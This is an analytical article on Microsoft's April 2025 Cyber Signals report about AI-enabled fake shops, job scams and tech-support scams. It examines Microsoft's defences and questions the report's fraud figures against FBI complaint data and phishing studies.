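# Microsoft's April 2025 Cyber Signals report on AI-powered scams and fraud

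## What is Microsoft's April 2025 report, and what does it say?

*AI-powered deception: Emerging fraud threats and countermeasures* is a short public report that Microsoft published on 16 April 2025. It is Issue 9 of Cyber Signals, an occasional series that covers one security threat at a time. The report is about AI-enabled fraud, in which AI made some of the content or did some of the work. Microsoft argues that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) has made fake online shops, job scams and similar schemes cheaper to run and harder to recognise, and it describes the tools it has built to counter them. The report also gives totals for the fraud Microsoft stopped over the previous year, whether or not AI was involved.

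Issue 9 is an example of a misuse disclosure, a company's public account of how criminals or others abused its products or services.

### The Cyber Signals series

Microsoft started the *Cyber Signals* series on 3 February 2022. In its announcement, *Cyber Signals* (2022), Microsoft promised a quarterly brief for chief information security officers and other executives who set security and privacy policy. The first issue dealt with identity, meaning how people prove who they are when they log in. Other early issues on Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* page covered sporting events and household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Issue 6, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), covered AI as both a threat and a defence. Issue 7, *Inside the growing risk of gift card fraud*, followed one criminal group that steals from gift card systems, and Issue 8,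 *Education under siege*, was about schools and universities. The series had therefore covered both AI and fraud before Issue 9 combined them.

Microsoft had published nine issues of *Cyber Signals* by April 2025, while a quarterly schedule would have produced about thirteen. No Issue 10 seems to have followed. Microsoft's *Threat landscape*, an index of its publications on threats, listed no later issue in June 2026. In late November 2026, the *Cyber Signals* series page still described the fraud issue as the "next edition".

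Microsoft (2025) nevertheless repeated the figures in October 2025 in the *Digital Defense Report*, its longer annual security report, and Microsoft (2026) quoted them again in February 2026 in a post for companies that resell its cloud services.

### Contents and argument

Issue 9 opens with a "security snapshot" of three figures, followed by a threat briefing on three kinds of scam, a section on defences, a profile of Microsoft's head of anti-fraud work, and a short note on methodology. The data are mostly telemetry, meaning data that a company's products send back about how people use and attack them.

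Microsoft reports that from April 2024 to April 2025 it thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts. That figure includes attempts that would not have lost anyone money. Microsoft also rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to join its partner programmes and blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-ups an hour. Bot sign-ups are attempts by automated programs, which may or may not use AI, to open accounts.

These scams rely on social engineering, which means tricking people, rather than breaking software, to get money, information or access. According to Microsoft, criminals can now use AI tools before contacting a victim to scan the web for information about a company and build detailed profiles of its employees, which helps them make the trick convincing. They then use AI to write and illustrate the lure, such as a phishing email (a message that poses as a trusted sender to extract passwords or money),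 a job advert or a set of product photographs. They can add a cloned voice or a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio or video that imitates a person. Finally, they create a fake business around the lure, with an invented company history, customer testimonials and a chatbot that fends off complaints. Microsoft says AI cuts the time needed to set up a fake shop from days or weeks to minutes, and that doing so takes little technical knowledge. It gives no measurements or worked example to support the time comparison.

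Microsoft claims that AI makes scams cheaper and faster to produce, and more polished. None of this amounts to a new type of crime, and Microsoft writes in its *Digital Defense Report* that the core tactics of fraud remain unchanged.

Issue 9 does not name the tools the criminals use. It mentions only legitimate apps that people misuse and "more fraud-oriented tools" from the criminal underground, so a reader cannot tell whether Microsoft's own AI products were among them. Microsoft places much of the activity in China and Europe, particularly Germany. It attributes Germany's share partly to the country being one of the largest online markets in the European Union. That explanation would also apply to fraud without AI, since it ties the amount of fraud to the amount of commerce.

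The briefing then describes the three schemes. In e-commerce fraud, criminals deceive shoppers with convincing fake shops. In job fraud, they post fake vacancies to get money or personal details from applicants. In tech-support scams, they pose as IT staff and talk people into paying for needless repairs or handing over control of a computer. This last scheme fits the argument least well, because Microsoft did not observe AI in its main example, a group it calls Storm-1811. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts*, published the next day, nevertheless attributed to Microsoft the claim that AI was likely used in the early stages of those attacks.

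### Kelly Bissell

The report profiles Kelly Bissell, Microsoft's corporate vice president for anti-fraud and product abuse. He came to security in 1990, when he noticed that someone had logged into a telephone switch to make free long-distance calls, and traced the intruder to Romania. He later worked at Accenture and Deloitte and managed Microsoft's incident-response team. In the profile, he calls for companies to adopt AI faster to detect fraud sooner. He thinks Microsoft can do little alone. He wants technology companies to build fraud protection into their products, the public to know more about scams, and companies to share what they know about criminals with law enforcement.

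Bissell had described his job more fully two months earlier, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Microsoft’s CVP of Fraud on Combating Ecosystem Abuse* (2025). It covers stolen credit cards, hijacked cloud accounts, lookalike web addresses, and abuse of email and of Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-call service. When the host asked what "product abuse" meant, Bissell named cryptocurrency mining on other people's cloud accounts, tech-support fraud and, as "an emerging one", deepfakes. The first two don't need generative AI, so his emphasis was rather different from that of the report, which has "AI-powered deception" in its title.

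### Microsoft's defences

Most of the defences in Issue 9 check a web address, the appearance of a page or the history of a connection, so they work without anyone knowing whether AI made the scam.

Fake shops need a web address that shoppers will trust. Criminals misspell a brand ("micorsoft.com"), swap in characters that look alike ("rn" for "m") or add a plausible extra word, according to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*. Microsoft's Edge browser has typo protection for mistyped addresses and domain-impersonation protection, which uses machine learning to recognise imitations. Issue 9 also describes a check made when someone creates a domain.

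Microsoft has since published a result for this kind of check. In *Stopping Domain Impersonation with AI* (2025), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Bissell described a model built on a Siamese neural network, which uses identical sub-networks to process two inputs and measure how similar they are. The model also considers a domain's owner, age and behavior. In its first month, it reviewed 259,000 domains and blocked 1,700, about 0.7%, and a person had to recheck one domain.

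Bissell called the false-positive rate "incredible", but a single recheck is weak evidence for that. Some legitimate owners may have gone elsewhere without complaining. Bissell also said he tracks the number of fakes that get through, but he didn't give it. The model checks only domains that people create on Microsoft's services or that registrars (the firms that sell domain names) pass on. It had been live for only a month in September 2025, so it is unclear whether this is the system Microsoft described in April or a successor.

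The best-documented defence is the scareware blocker in Edge. Scareware is a web page that fills the screen with a false warning, often about a virus, and urges the user to ring a fraudulent support number. Edge already used SmartScreen, a service that blocks known scam sites, but it cannot protect the first people to encounter a new scam. The blocker runs a computer-vision model on the user's own machine to check whether a page looks like a scam. Microsoft says that when the blocker suspects one, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning with a thumbnail of the page, and the user can close the page or continue. Microsoft's *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker* (2025), which announced the preview that January, reports that Edge blocked five times more scams in 2024 than three years before. That increase could reflect more scams or better blocking.

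Microsoft published results from the preview in October 2025, in *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025). The blocker caught new scams hours or even days before they appeared on global blocklists, and each user's report protected about 50 other people on average. By then, Microsoft had turned the blocker on by default on most Windows and Mac computers.

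Microsoft also acknowledged that one scam, which posed as law enforcement and demanded payment to unlock the computer, had reached 30% of its targets before the first user report arrived. When the same scam returned on a new site, SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5% of its targets. The improvement may be larger than the difference between these figures, because the 30% covers only the period before the first report, while the 5% covers the whole period before blocking began. However, the comparison covers only two appearances of one scam. Microsoft did not publish a false alarm rate with these results and gave no indication that AI had made the page.

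The main changes for tech-support scams are in Quick Assist, the Windows tool that lets one person see or control another's computer remotely. Users now see a warning about scams and must tick a box before they let anyone in, but the scammer is usually on the phone at that moment and can tell the victim to tick it. Quick Assist also ends the session automatically if Microsoft's risk signals point to a scam, which does not rely on the victim's judgement. Microsoft says it blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day, or 5.46% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 81,000 attempts a day. Microsoft itself classifies attempts as suspicious, and Issue 9 has no estimate of how many really were scams. Six months later Microsoft was still advising employers to warn staff about fake IT support workers who ask them to run Quick Assist.

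Issue 9 has much less on LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network. It mentions LinkedIn's "AI-powered fake job detection systems" but doesn't explain how they work or give the number of adverts they have caught.

Microsoft's broadest measure is a policy it calls "Fraud-resistant by Design", which since January 2025 has required its product teams to assess the risk of fraud and build in controls while they are still designing a product. The policy reflects the view that users should not have to be experts to stay safe. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud-prevention programmes at AARP, an American nonprofit for older adults, makes a similar point in Microsoft's *Deceived, not hacked*, calling education only one important part of the solution.

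Evidence that the rule works is harder to find. In an April 2025 progress report on its company-wide security programme, Microsoft credited "new policies", detection models and investigation methods with stopping the $4 billion. But the design rule was in force for only about the last quarter of those twelve months, and design changes take time to reach customers, so it can have contributed little. On a later page for partners, Microsoft restates the policy as "embedding fraud prevention into product development" but gives no results. The 2025 *Digital Defense Report* had a chapter on fraud where an update might have gone, but the contents list of the next edition (Microsoft, 2026) shows no separate fraud chapter.

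### The advice to the public

Microsoft also gives advice to shoppers, job seekers and employers. Some of it is sound, but some is poorly suited to the threats described a few paragraphs earlier.

Microsoft tells readers to verify a website by checking for https at the start of its address. Https means that the browser has an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar. Anyone who controls a domain can get the necessary certificate, often for free, including a scammer who has registered a misspelt brand name. A shop without https is best avoided, but the presence of https doesn't show that a shop is honest. Microsoft also recommends Edge's typo protection, which helps less when people reach a site by clicking an advert, as Microsoft says the victims of many scam sites do.

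Microsoft warns shoppers about fake AI-generated reviews and testimonials, but its next tip is to cross-check reviews before buying. It does not mention that reviews on an independent site are more reliable than those on the shop's own pages. Similarly, it tells job seekers to check an employer on LinkedIn, even though it also says that fraudsters hijack real company profiles and invent recruiters.

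Microsoft's advice on video interviews lists lip-sync delays, robotic speech and odd facial expressions as possible signs of a deepfake. These are still grounds for suspicion in 2026, but their absence is no longer much reassurance. By October 2025 Microsoft was warning that a deepfake can imitate blinking and head-turning well enough to defeat liveness tests, the automated checks that a real person is in front of the camera. A year later Microsoft (2026) wrote that authentic and synthetic content were becoming harder to tell apart, and that security was moving "from implicit trust toward explicit verification". Lip-sync delays can also make an honest interviewer look fake, since a poor connection causes them too.

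Microsoft similarly advises employers to use detection software to find interviews in which face and speech do not match. This defence relies on flaws that better deepfakes will not have. Microsoft's stronger suggestion is that job sites require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, for employers' accounts. This makes a real company's account harder to hijack, though it would not stop a fraudster from opening a new one under a false name. To prevent that, job sites would also need to check who the employer is, and Microsoft recommends its own Verified ID service for this.

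The report's most durable tips do not require anyone to spot AI. They concern what the other person asks for and how they want it, which better video does not change. The report advises people not to pay upfront for training, certificates or a background check, and not to pay a shop by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, which lack the fraud protection of other methods. It also advises them to withhold bank details and Social Security numbers from employers they have not verified, treat unsolicited offers of tech support as scams, and confirm a recruiter's identity through the company's official website. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Bissell described a deepfaked chief executive who appeared on a video call, in what looked like her own office, and asked the finance team to wire money for an acquisition. The attempt failed because the team checked back.

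Microsoft also warns about unofficial channels, such as WhatsApp, text messages and free email addresses, but these are a less reliable sign of fraud. Some small employers use Gmail, and a fraudster with a lookalike domain or a hijacked company account can write from an address that appears official.

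## Is AI behind the fake shops, job scams and tech-support scams it describes?

Criminals can run all three schemes without generative AI, though some now use it. The best evidence of this comes from fake shops, whose operators have accidentally left their instructions to a chatbot in product listings. Microsoft gives no example of its own of AI being used in job scams or tech-support scams. Only about 2% of complaints to the FBI's cybercrime centre in 2025 mention AI.

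### Fake shops

A fake shop can take payment for goods that never arrive, or steal the customer's card details. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a criminal network that sometimes did both to the same person. The shop showed a false payment page that copied the card details, then an error message, then a working payment page that charged for the order.

The BogusBazaar network of fake shops helps test Microsoft's claim that AI has cut set-up time from days or weeks to minutes. It began taking orders in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and went on to take more than a million across over 75,000 domains. A core team ran the servers and software, and franchisees ran the shops. The network built the shops semi-automatically on WordPress, a common website system, gave each a customised name and logo, and put about 200 on a typical server. Marx does not mention generative AI.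 If the group set up its domains over three years, it averaged nearly 70 a day. "Days or weeks" may be right for a beginner who builds one shop by hand, but AI can save much less time for organised groups, which had already automated most of the work.

Ready-made shop software has a similar effect. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* traces one network to Sellvia, a legitimate American platform that supplies templates, product catalogues and payment processing. Malwarebytes found six shop designs, which were cosmetic variations on two.

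Criminals can also reuse a website template and copy a real shop's product text, which leaves little for AI to write. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) describes DoppelCart, a cluster of 118,787 domains found by the German security company Nebty. The shops imitate more than 44,000 brands and copy the retailers' descriptions and images. Some load the images directly from the retailers' servers. Malwarebytes says AI website builders make cloning easy, but the DoppelCart findings it reports concern shared code and infrastructure, including identical build files in about 96% of the confirmed shops.

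Other networks do use AI. Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down fraudulent websites, first saw AI-written product descriptions in fake shops in July 2024. Its *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* (2024) shows listings that criminals had copied from Amazon and rewritten with a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. Some still contained the model's introductory remarks. In one, the whole description was an instruction to rewrite a text in under 500 words without changing its meaning.

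The instructions also show that the operators wanted the AI to add keywords and avoid duplicate wording, which Netcraft thinks was probably meant to improve their position in search results. This is a more modest use than Microsoft describes, where scammers use AI to invent a shop's history and customers.

Netcraft goes further and credits LLMs with "powering the surge" in fake shops, whose domains rose 110% from August to October 2024. Its own figures make that doubtful, because it had reported a 135% rise before the 2023 holidays, months before it first saw AI-written product descriptions. The shopping season can therefore produce a jump of this size without such descriptions.

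Netcraft has also counted websites with AI-generated text. The number rose from 165 domains a day around 1 January 2024 to 450 a day around 31 July, according to Security Today's *Scam Sites at Scale* (2024). The count includes phishing sites as well as shops, and Netcraft attributed the July spike to a single operator of fake shops. Overall numbers were lower in Netcraft's *Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift* (2025) because one large group had cut its activity sharply around September. Netcraft reported only "early signs" of AI-generated text, images and entire fraudulent websites that season, more than six months after Microsoft had described AI-generated storefronts as current practice.

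Microsoft's claim about customer-service chatbots has the least support. The report says these chatbots stall customers with scripted excuses to delay chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment. Microsoft gives no example, and neither Marx nor Netcraft describes such a chatbot. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025), a study of Japanese data collected from May 2022, found several groups using another, newer trick on customers who want a refund. The groups offer the refund through a payment app, then lead the customer through steps that send money to the fraudster.

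### Job scams

In the job scam Microsoft describes, people who answer a fake advert go through what looks like a normal hiring process until the "employer" asks for a fee, or for bank details, supposedly to check the application. Microsoft says scammers use AI to write the adverts, send the emails and conduct interviews, which makes the offer more believable. Microsoft does not describe a specific case or say how often this happens.

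The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has published some figures, but they are hard to match to Microsoft's scenario. The employment entry in the AI section of IC3's annual report for 2025 describes almost the reverse. A fake applicant uses a spoofed or deepfaked voice in an online interview, and the lip movements or coughs on screen don't match the sound. The applicant usually wants to get into the employer's computer network, so the employer is the victim. Microsoft's advice that companies scan interviews for deepfakes also suits this fraud better than the one Microsoft describes.

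IC3 then gives losses of almost $13 million for "AI-involved employment type scams". However, it defines employment fraud as a crime against someone who believes they have a legitimate job and loses money or launders it, which is much closer to what Microsoft describes. The text and the dollar figure may therefore refer to different crimes, so the figure can't show how much job seekers lost to AI-assisted scams.

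Cryptocurrency is linked to far more of the employment fraud losses than AI is. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $288 million of the $363 million lost in 2025, or 79%, while those that mention AI account for about 3%. Losses had already risen from $70 million in 2023 to $264 million in 2024, but IC3 did not track AI in those years, so its data can't show whether AI contributed.

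### Tech-support scams

In Microsoft's main example in Issue 9, the Storm-1811 attacks of 2024, the attackers posed as IT support, as tech-support scammers usually do. The attacks led to a more damaging crime than charging for needless repairs, because the group deploys ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

Microsoft began to see the attacks in mid-April 2024 and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft’s Quick Assist used in scam to drop Black Basta ransomware*, issued a warning on 15 May. In some of the attacks, the group first flooded an employee's inbox by signing the address up to many email subscriptions. Someone claiming to be from IT support then rang the employee and offered to stop the spam, which was easy to believe because the spam was real.

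The caller asked the employee to press Ctrl, Windows and Q, which opens Quick Assist, and to type in a code. The employee shared their screen by clicking "Allow", then gave the caller full control by approving a second request. The attacker then ran a command that downloaded malicious files. Some were disguised as spam filter updates and asked for the employee's password.

After the call, the group explored the company's network and moved to other computers. In several cases it then installed Black Basta ransomware throughout the network. At the end of May the group also began sending messages and making calls on Microsoft Teams from accounts with names such as "Help Desk". Microsoft suspended the accounts it identified.

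Microsoft says in Issue 9 that it saw no AI in these attacks, and includes them to show that fraud risk can be high without it. The method also required no rare skill. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* describes how criminals using another ransomware, 3AM, adopted the same combination of flooded inboxes and fake help-desk calls.

Microsoft's statement doesn't prove that the callers never used AI. Microsoft could examine the accounts and downloaded files, but it probably had no recordings of the phone calls, where a voice changer would have been audible. In its October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft says that tech-support scammers now use AI to alter their voices. It doesn't say how many do, so the change between the reports could reflect a few cases or a widespread practice.

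### How many complaints mention AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracked AI separately for the first time in 2025. It labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the year's totals as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses were AI-related.

The shares for Microsoft's three schemes are mostly lower. The percentages in this table are calculated from IC3's figures.

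| IC3 category | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-payment/non-delivery (closest to fake shops) | 609 of 56,478 (1.1%) | $3.7m of $503.4m (0.7%) |
| Employment | 691 of 24,688 (2.8%) | $12.6m of $362.9m (3.5%) |
| Tech and customer support | 574 of 47,794 (1.2%) | $19.5m of $2,134.7m (0.9%) |
| Investment | 4,356 of 72,984 (6.0%) | $632.0m of $8,648.6m (7.3%) |

IC3 has no category for fake shops. Its non-payment/non-delivery category also covers sellers who shipped goods and were never paid, while a shop that steals card details may count as card fraud instead.

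The three categories closest to the schemes Microsoft's report focuses on account for about $36 million, or 4% of all AI-related losses. Investment fraud accounts for 71%. According to IC3, investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse an investment. Investment fraud is not one of the report's three schemes, although it is the category in which victims most often mention AI.

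All these figures are uncertain, because IC3 labels a complaint AI-related whenever it refers to AI. A victim who did not realise a voice was cloned will not mention AI. Others may blame AI for a message that a person wrote. The definition would also cover a scam that sells a non-existent AI trading program, even if the scammer used no AI. When AI did play a part, the whole loss counts as AI-related, although the victim might have lost the money anyway.

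SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true only if the missed cases outweigh the mistaken ones, which is plausible but unproven. IC3 similarly infers from total investment losses of more than $8 billion that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would be the same if most of those scams did not use AI.

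The tables also list only 13,496 AI-related complaints by type of crime, or 60% of the total, compared with 76% for complaints of all kinds. The shares for individual schemes could therefore be somewhat higher than they appear.

Even researchers who can read the scam messages have difficulty telling whether AI was involved. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit. Scams that try to get the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available. The timing suggests AI may have contributed, but the researchers could not tell AI-written messages from human ones and did not estimate how much of the rise was due to AI.

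### Do AI-written lures work better?

Even if AI were used in only a small share of fraud, it could matter by making those scams much more persuasive. In the October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft wrote that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% of standard ones. The figures come from a small experiment on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported it in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

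The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card. They told them to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. Each participant gave an affiliation and a field of work, which the AI tool used as a starting point to search the web and build a profile. The team then divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25:

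- The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. 12% clicked.
- Another group received an email by human experts that offered students research work. 54% clicked.
- The fully automated group received emails that the AI had researched and written for each person. 54% clicked.
- The last group received similar AI emails that a person had checked and could edit. 56% clicked.

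Microsoft compares the 54% click rate for AI-written emails with the 12% rate for generic spam, but leaves out the emails written by human experts, which also got 54%. The difference therefore shows the advantage of a well-targeted email over generic spam, whoever writes it. The groups were also small, with about three people clicking on the generic spam and 13 or 14 on the AI emails. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates for the same 101 people.

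AI's clear advantage was cost. A person needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand, while the automated process cost around four cents. The human experts had avoided most of that work by sending everyone in their group the same email, which is only possible when the targets have a lot in common.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a much larger trial, in which 7,741 employees of a German university were sent emails as part of the university's security training. The click rate was 10.0% for personalised AI emails, 3.7% for generic AI emails and 4.1% for generic emails written by people. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or about 24%.

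Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. The roughly 3,700 employees with no public information could receive only generic emails. Some employees with public profiles also received generic emails, and between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI-written version, depending on how much information was available. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by about half. It made hardly any difference for the people with the most public information, with 6.3% clicking on personalised emails and 5.6% on generic ones.

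BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute behind the trial, argues that the true effect is larger, since the researchers used simple models and had warned the staff in advance. Those are good reasons to expect more clicks in a real attack, but the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal could not arrange. Both trials used models well behind the best available in late 2026, so neither shows what current AI can do.

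*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial at an educational organisation, also found AI-written emails about as effective as human-written ones. The trials support Microsoft's claim that AI makes tailored deception cheaper, but give much less support to the idea that AI deceives people better than a competent human does.

These trials also tested only emails, mostly on people at universities, and a click is several steps away from a loss. Nobody in them had to trust an unfamiliar shop, accept a job or let a caller control their computer. The type of scam may matter. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants generally found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, but scareware, a common opening for tech-support scams, was among the AI-written types they trusted least.

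## What do the $4 billion and 1.6 million sign-ups an hour count?

Both figures count attempts that Microsoft says it blocked. Neither separates AI-enabled fraud from the rest or measures money saved. Microsoft has published too little about its method for outsiders to calculate what share involved AI.

### The $4 billion

Microsoft explains in one sentence at the end of Issue 9 that the $4 billion covers 12 months of attempted fraud against Microsoft and its customers, both consumers and businesses. Some of these attempts therefore targeted Microsoft itself, presumably including attempts to buy its services with stolen cards. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the total those attempts make up, break the total down by product or type of fraud, or give an error rate.

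Microsoft also doesn't explain how it put a dollar value on each attempt. If a criminal orders $900 of software with a stolen card, the attempt is worth $900, at least at the list price. A scam phone call has no dollar amount until the victim agrees to pay, so Microsoft would have to assume one or leave the call out. The total seems to include both kinds of fraud, because the October 2025 *Digital Defense Report* describes it as $4 billion worth of "fraudulent transactions and scams".

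Small changes in the amount assumed for each blocked attempt would change the total a lot. Microsoft blocked about 14 billion sign-ups over the year, so valuing each at 29 cents would produce the whole $4 billion. Microsoft also reports blocking 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connections a day, and valuing each of those at about $2,500 would produce the same total. The average loss in IC3's tech-support complaints for 2025 was nearly $45,000, and at that amount per connection, a year of blocked connections would come to $72 billion. Microsoft obviously didn't value them that way, and may not have included them in the $4 billion.

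Takedowns of scam websites probably make up little of the $4 billion. In *As scammers latch on to artificial intelligence* (2025), a story by Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, Bissell said Microsoft had shut down about 450 "malicious" scam websites in the previous year. Each takedown would have to account for almost $9 million to reach $4 billion.

Even with exact prices, the amount that criminals attempt to take differs from the loss that a company prevents. In this invented example, a shop's fraud filter blocks the following orders in one day:

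| Blocked orders | Amount attempted | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A thief tries ten stolen cards, one after another, to buy the same $1,000 laptop | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| A thief orders $3,000 of goods on a card that the bank has already cancelled | $3,000 | $0 |
| A genuine customer orders a $2,000 camera while on holiday abroad | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total | $15,000 | $1,000 |

The shop could report in good faith that it had blocked $15,000 of fraud, even though it had prevented only $1,000 in losses and turned away a real customer.

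The first row resembles "card testing", which Microsoft lists among the main uses of malicious bots. Card testing means trying stolen cards in bulk to find out which still work. A total that counts every try will grow much faster than the potential loss. The total can also be too low, because a thief who got the laptop might have come back for more, so blocking him could prevent purchases he never attempted. The $4 billion is probably above the prevented loss, since bots can easily repeat attempts, but this is a guess.

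AI-related complaints make up about 4% of losses in IC3's data, but that share is also a poor guide to how much of the $4 billion involved AI. IC3 counts money that victims say they lost, mostly in frauds that nobody blocked.

### The 1.6 million sign-ups

At 1.6 million an hour, Microsoft would block about 14 billion sign-ups a year, more than the number of people in the world. The figure counts attempts, and one program can make thousands of them. A blocked bot can also try again immediately, so better blocking may raise the number.

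Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 includes a figure that is hard to reconcile with 1.6 million an hour. It states that "bad bots" made more than 90% of the 15.9 billion requests to create Microsoft accounts in the first half of 2025. That is over 14.3 billion requests in six months, or about 3.3 million an hour. The next sentence of the report repeats the rate of 1.6 million blocked attempts an hour, this time for "the entire year". That rate adds up to about 14 billion blocked attempts in a year, which is fewer than the bot requests in six months. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference.

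Growth is one possible explanation. Issue 9 covers April 2024 to April 2025, which includes only the first three and a half months of 2025. If bots were already making 3.3 million requests an hour in those months, they would have to average about 0.9 million an hour over the rest of the period for the full-year average to be 1.6 million. That would mean bot sign-ups more than tripled around the turn of the year, which is a big increase but possible.

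However, growth can't be the whole explanation if "the entire year" means the *Digital Defense Report*'s usual period, July 2024 to June 2025. The 14.3 billion requests from the first half of 2025 alone would exceed the 14 billion blocked over that full year.

Microsoft may also let some bots open accounts and catch them later. In the same chapter, it advises other organisations to deactivate accounts they identify as fraudulent after sign-up. If Microsoft does this itself, the 1.6 million would leave out many bots that got past the first check, and would be less reassuring than it seems. Alternatively, a bot may send several requests for each account it tries to open, and Microsoft may count requests in one figure and accounts in the other.

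The stated scopes of the two figures make them harder to reconcile. The 15.9 billion covers requests for Microsoft accounts, while the 1.6 million covers sign-ups "across its services". The October wording also adds "fake" sign-ups to the bot-driven ones that Issue 9 mentioned, and a person can make a fake account by hand. The hourly figure therefore has the broader scope and ought to give the larger total.

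Microsoft says little about AI here. According to Microsoft, bots make many of the attempts and probably fill in invented details, for example a made-up name or an email address that AI produced. A few lines of code and a list of common names can produce such names and addresses without AI.

### Why criminals want accounts in bulk

A new account can give a criminal free trial resources for sending spam or running scams. It can also provide a throwaway "tenant" (an organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud) from which to launch attacks. Storm-1811's fake "Help Desk" accounts on Teams show how useful a plausible account can be. Microsoft suspends accounts when it detects abuse, so criminals need a steady supply of replacements, and some buy them from specialists.

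Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-1152 as the number one seller and creator of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and estimates that the group created 750 million of them. Microsoft took technical and legal action against the group with help from Arkose Labs, a company that helps websites keep out bots.

This trade doesn't need generative AI. A simple script can make up most of the details a sign-up form requires. The harder part is passing the tests meant to keep programs out, which sellers can do with image-recognition software or by paying people to solve them. Generative AI may make some of these steps easier, but a high number of bot sign-ups isn't evidence that anyone used it.

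Storm-1152 had 750 million accounts to sell, so it must have made at least that many sign-up attempts, and probably far more, since some would have failed. At 1.6 million an hour, Microsoft would block 750 million attempts in less than three weeks. A few groups of this size could therefore make many of the sign-up attempts that Microsoft blocks.

### Partner applications, Quick Assist and geography

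The 49,000 fraudulent applications to Microsoft's partner programmes come to about 134 a day. According to Microsoft, the applicants used fake or stolen identities to pose as legitimate partners. This figure is more concrete than the other two because it counts applications that Microsoft rejected. But it doesn't show how many criminals tried, since the same group can apply many times, or how common such fraud is, since Microsoft doesn't give the total number of applications. It also leaves out the fraudulent applications that Microsoft accepted by mistake.

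Microsoft does give a share for Quick Assist, where it blocks 5.46% of connection attempts, or about one in 18. That adds up to 1.6 million blocked attempts a year, the same as the number of sign-ups it blocks in an hour. Microsoft says it blocks connections with suspicious attributes, "such as associations with malicious actors or unverified connections". The second criterion is loose, since an unverified connection could come from a scammer or from someone helping a parent with a printer.

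Microsoft gives no numbers for its statement that much AI-powered fraud is "coming from China and Europe, specifically Germany". "Coming from" could refer to where the criminals live, where their servers are or where they find their victims. Microsoft's explanation, that Germany has a large online market, makes most sense if the phrase refers to victims.

China is harder to explain that way. Microsoft's *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the *Digital Defense Report*, ranks the countries whose customers were most often affected by cyber threats in the first half of 2025. Germany is fourth, with 3.3% of the total, and China is not in the top ten. But the ranking covers all cyber threats, so we can't tell from it what Microsoft meant about fraud.

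If Microsoft meant where the internet traffic came from, that is weak evidence of where the criminals are. Criminals can use residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections, often in another country. Microsoft recommends checking for these proxies to identify malicious bots.

Microsoft can't say where AI-powered fraud comes from without first separating it from other fraud. If its anti-fraud team can do this, Microsoft could also have published the AI share of the $4 billion.

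### How the $4 billion became an AI figure

In April 2025 Microsoft described the $4 billion as "fraud attempts" and didn't mention AI when explaining the total. But the figure appeared in a report called *AI-powered deception*, and many readers took it to be a total for AI scams.

KBI.Media's *Microsoft Report*, which came out the next day with comments from Microsoft's chief security officer for Australia and New Zealand, already linked the $4 billion more closely to AI. It states that "AI-assisted scams are on the rise" and gives the figure in the same sentence, as if one were evidence for the other. The text appears to be adapted from a press release. It warns readers never to give an employer their National Insurance number, a British identifier that few Australians have.

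Some headlines then dropped the distinction altogether. MSPoweruser ran *Microsoft used AI to defend against AI-powered scams worth $4 billion*, although the article's first sentence correctly refers to "fraud attempts". AIChief referred to "$4 billion worth of AI-driven fraud". The headline of a story by the technology journalist Dashveenjit put a rise in "AI-powered scams" next to the $4 billion but did not quite equate them. Infosecurity Magazine kept to "$4bn in Fraud Attempts". Part of the confusion may come from Microsoft's use of AI to detect fraud. A story about the $4 billion can therefore mention AI accurately even if none of the criminals used it.

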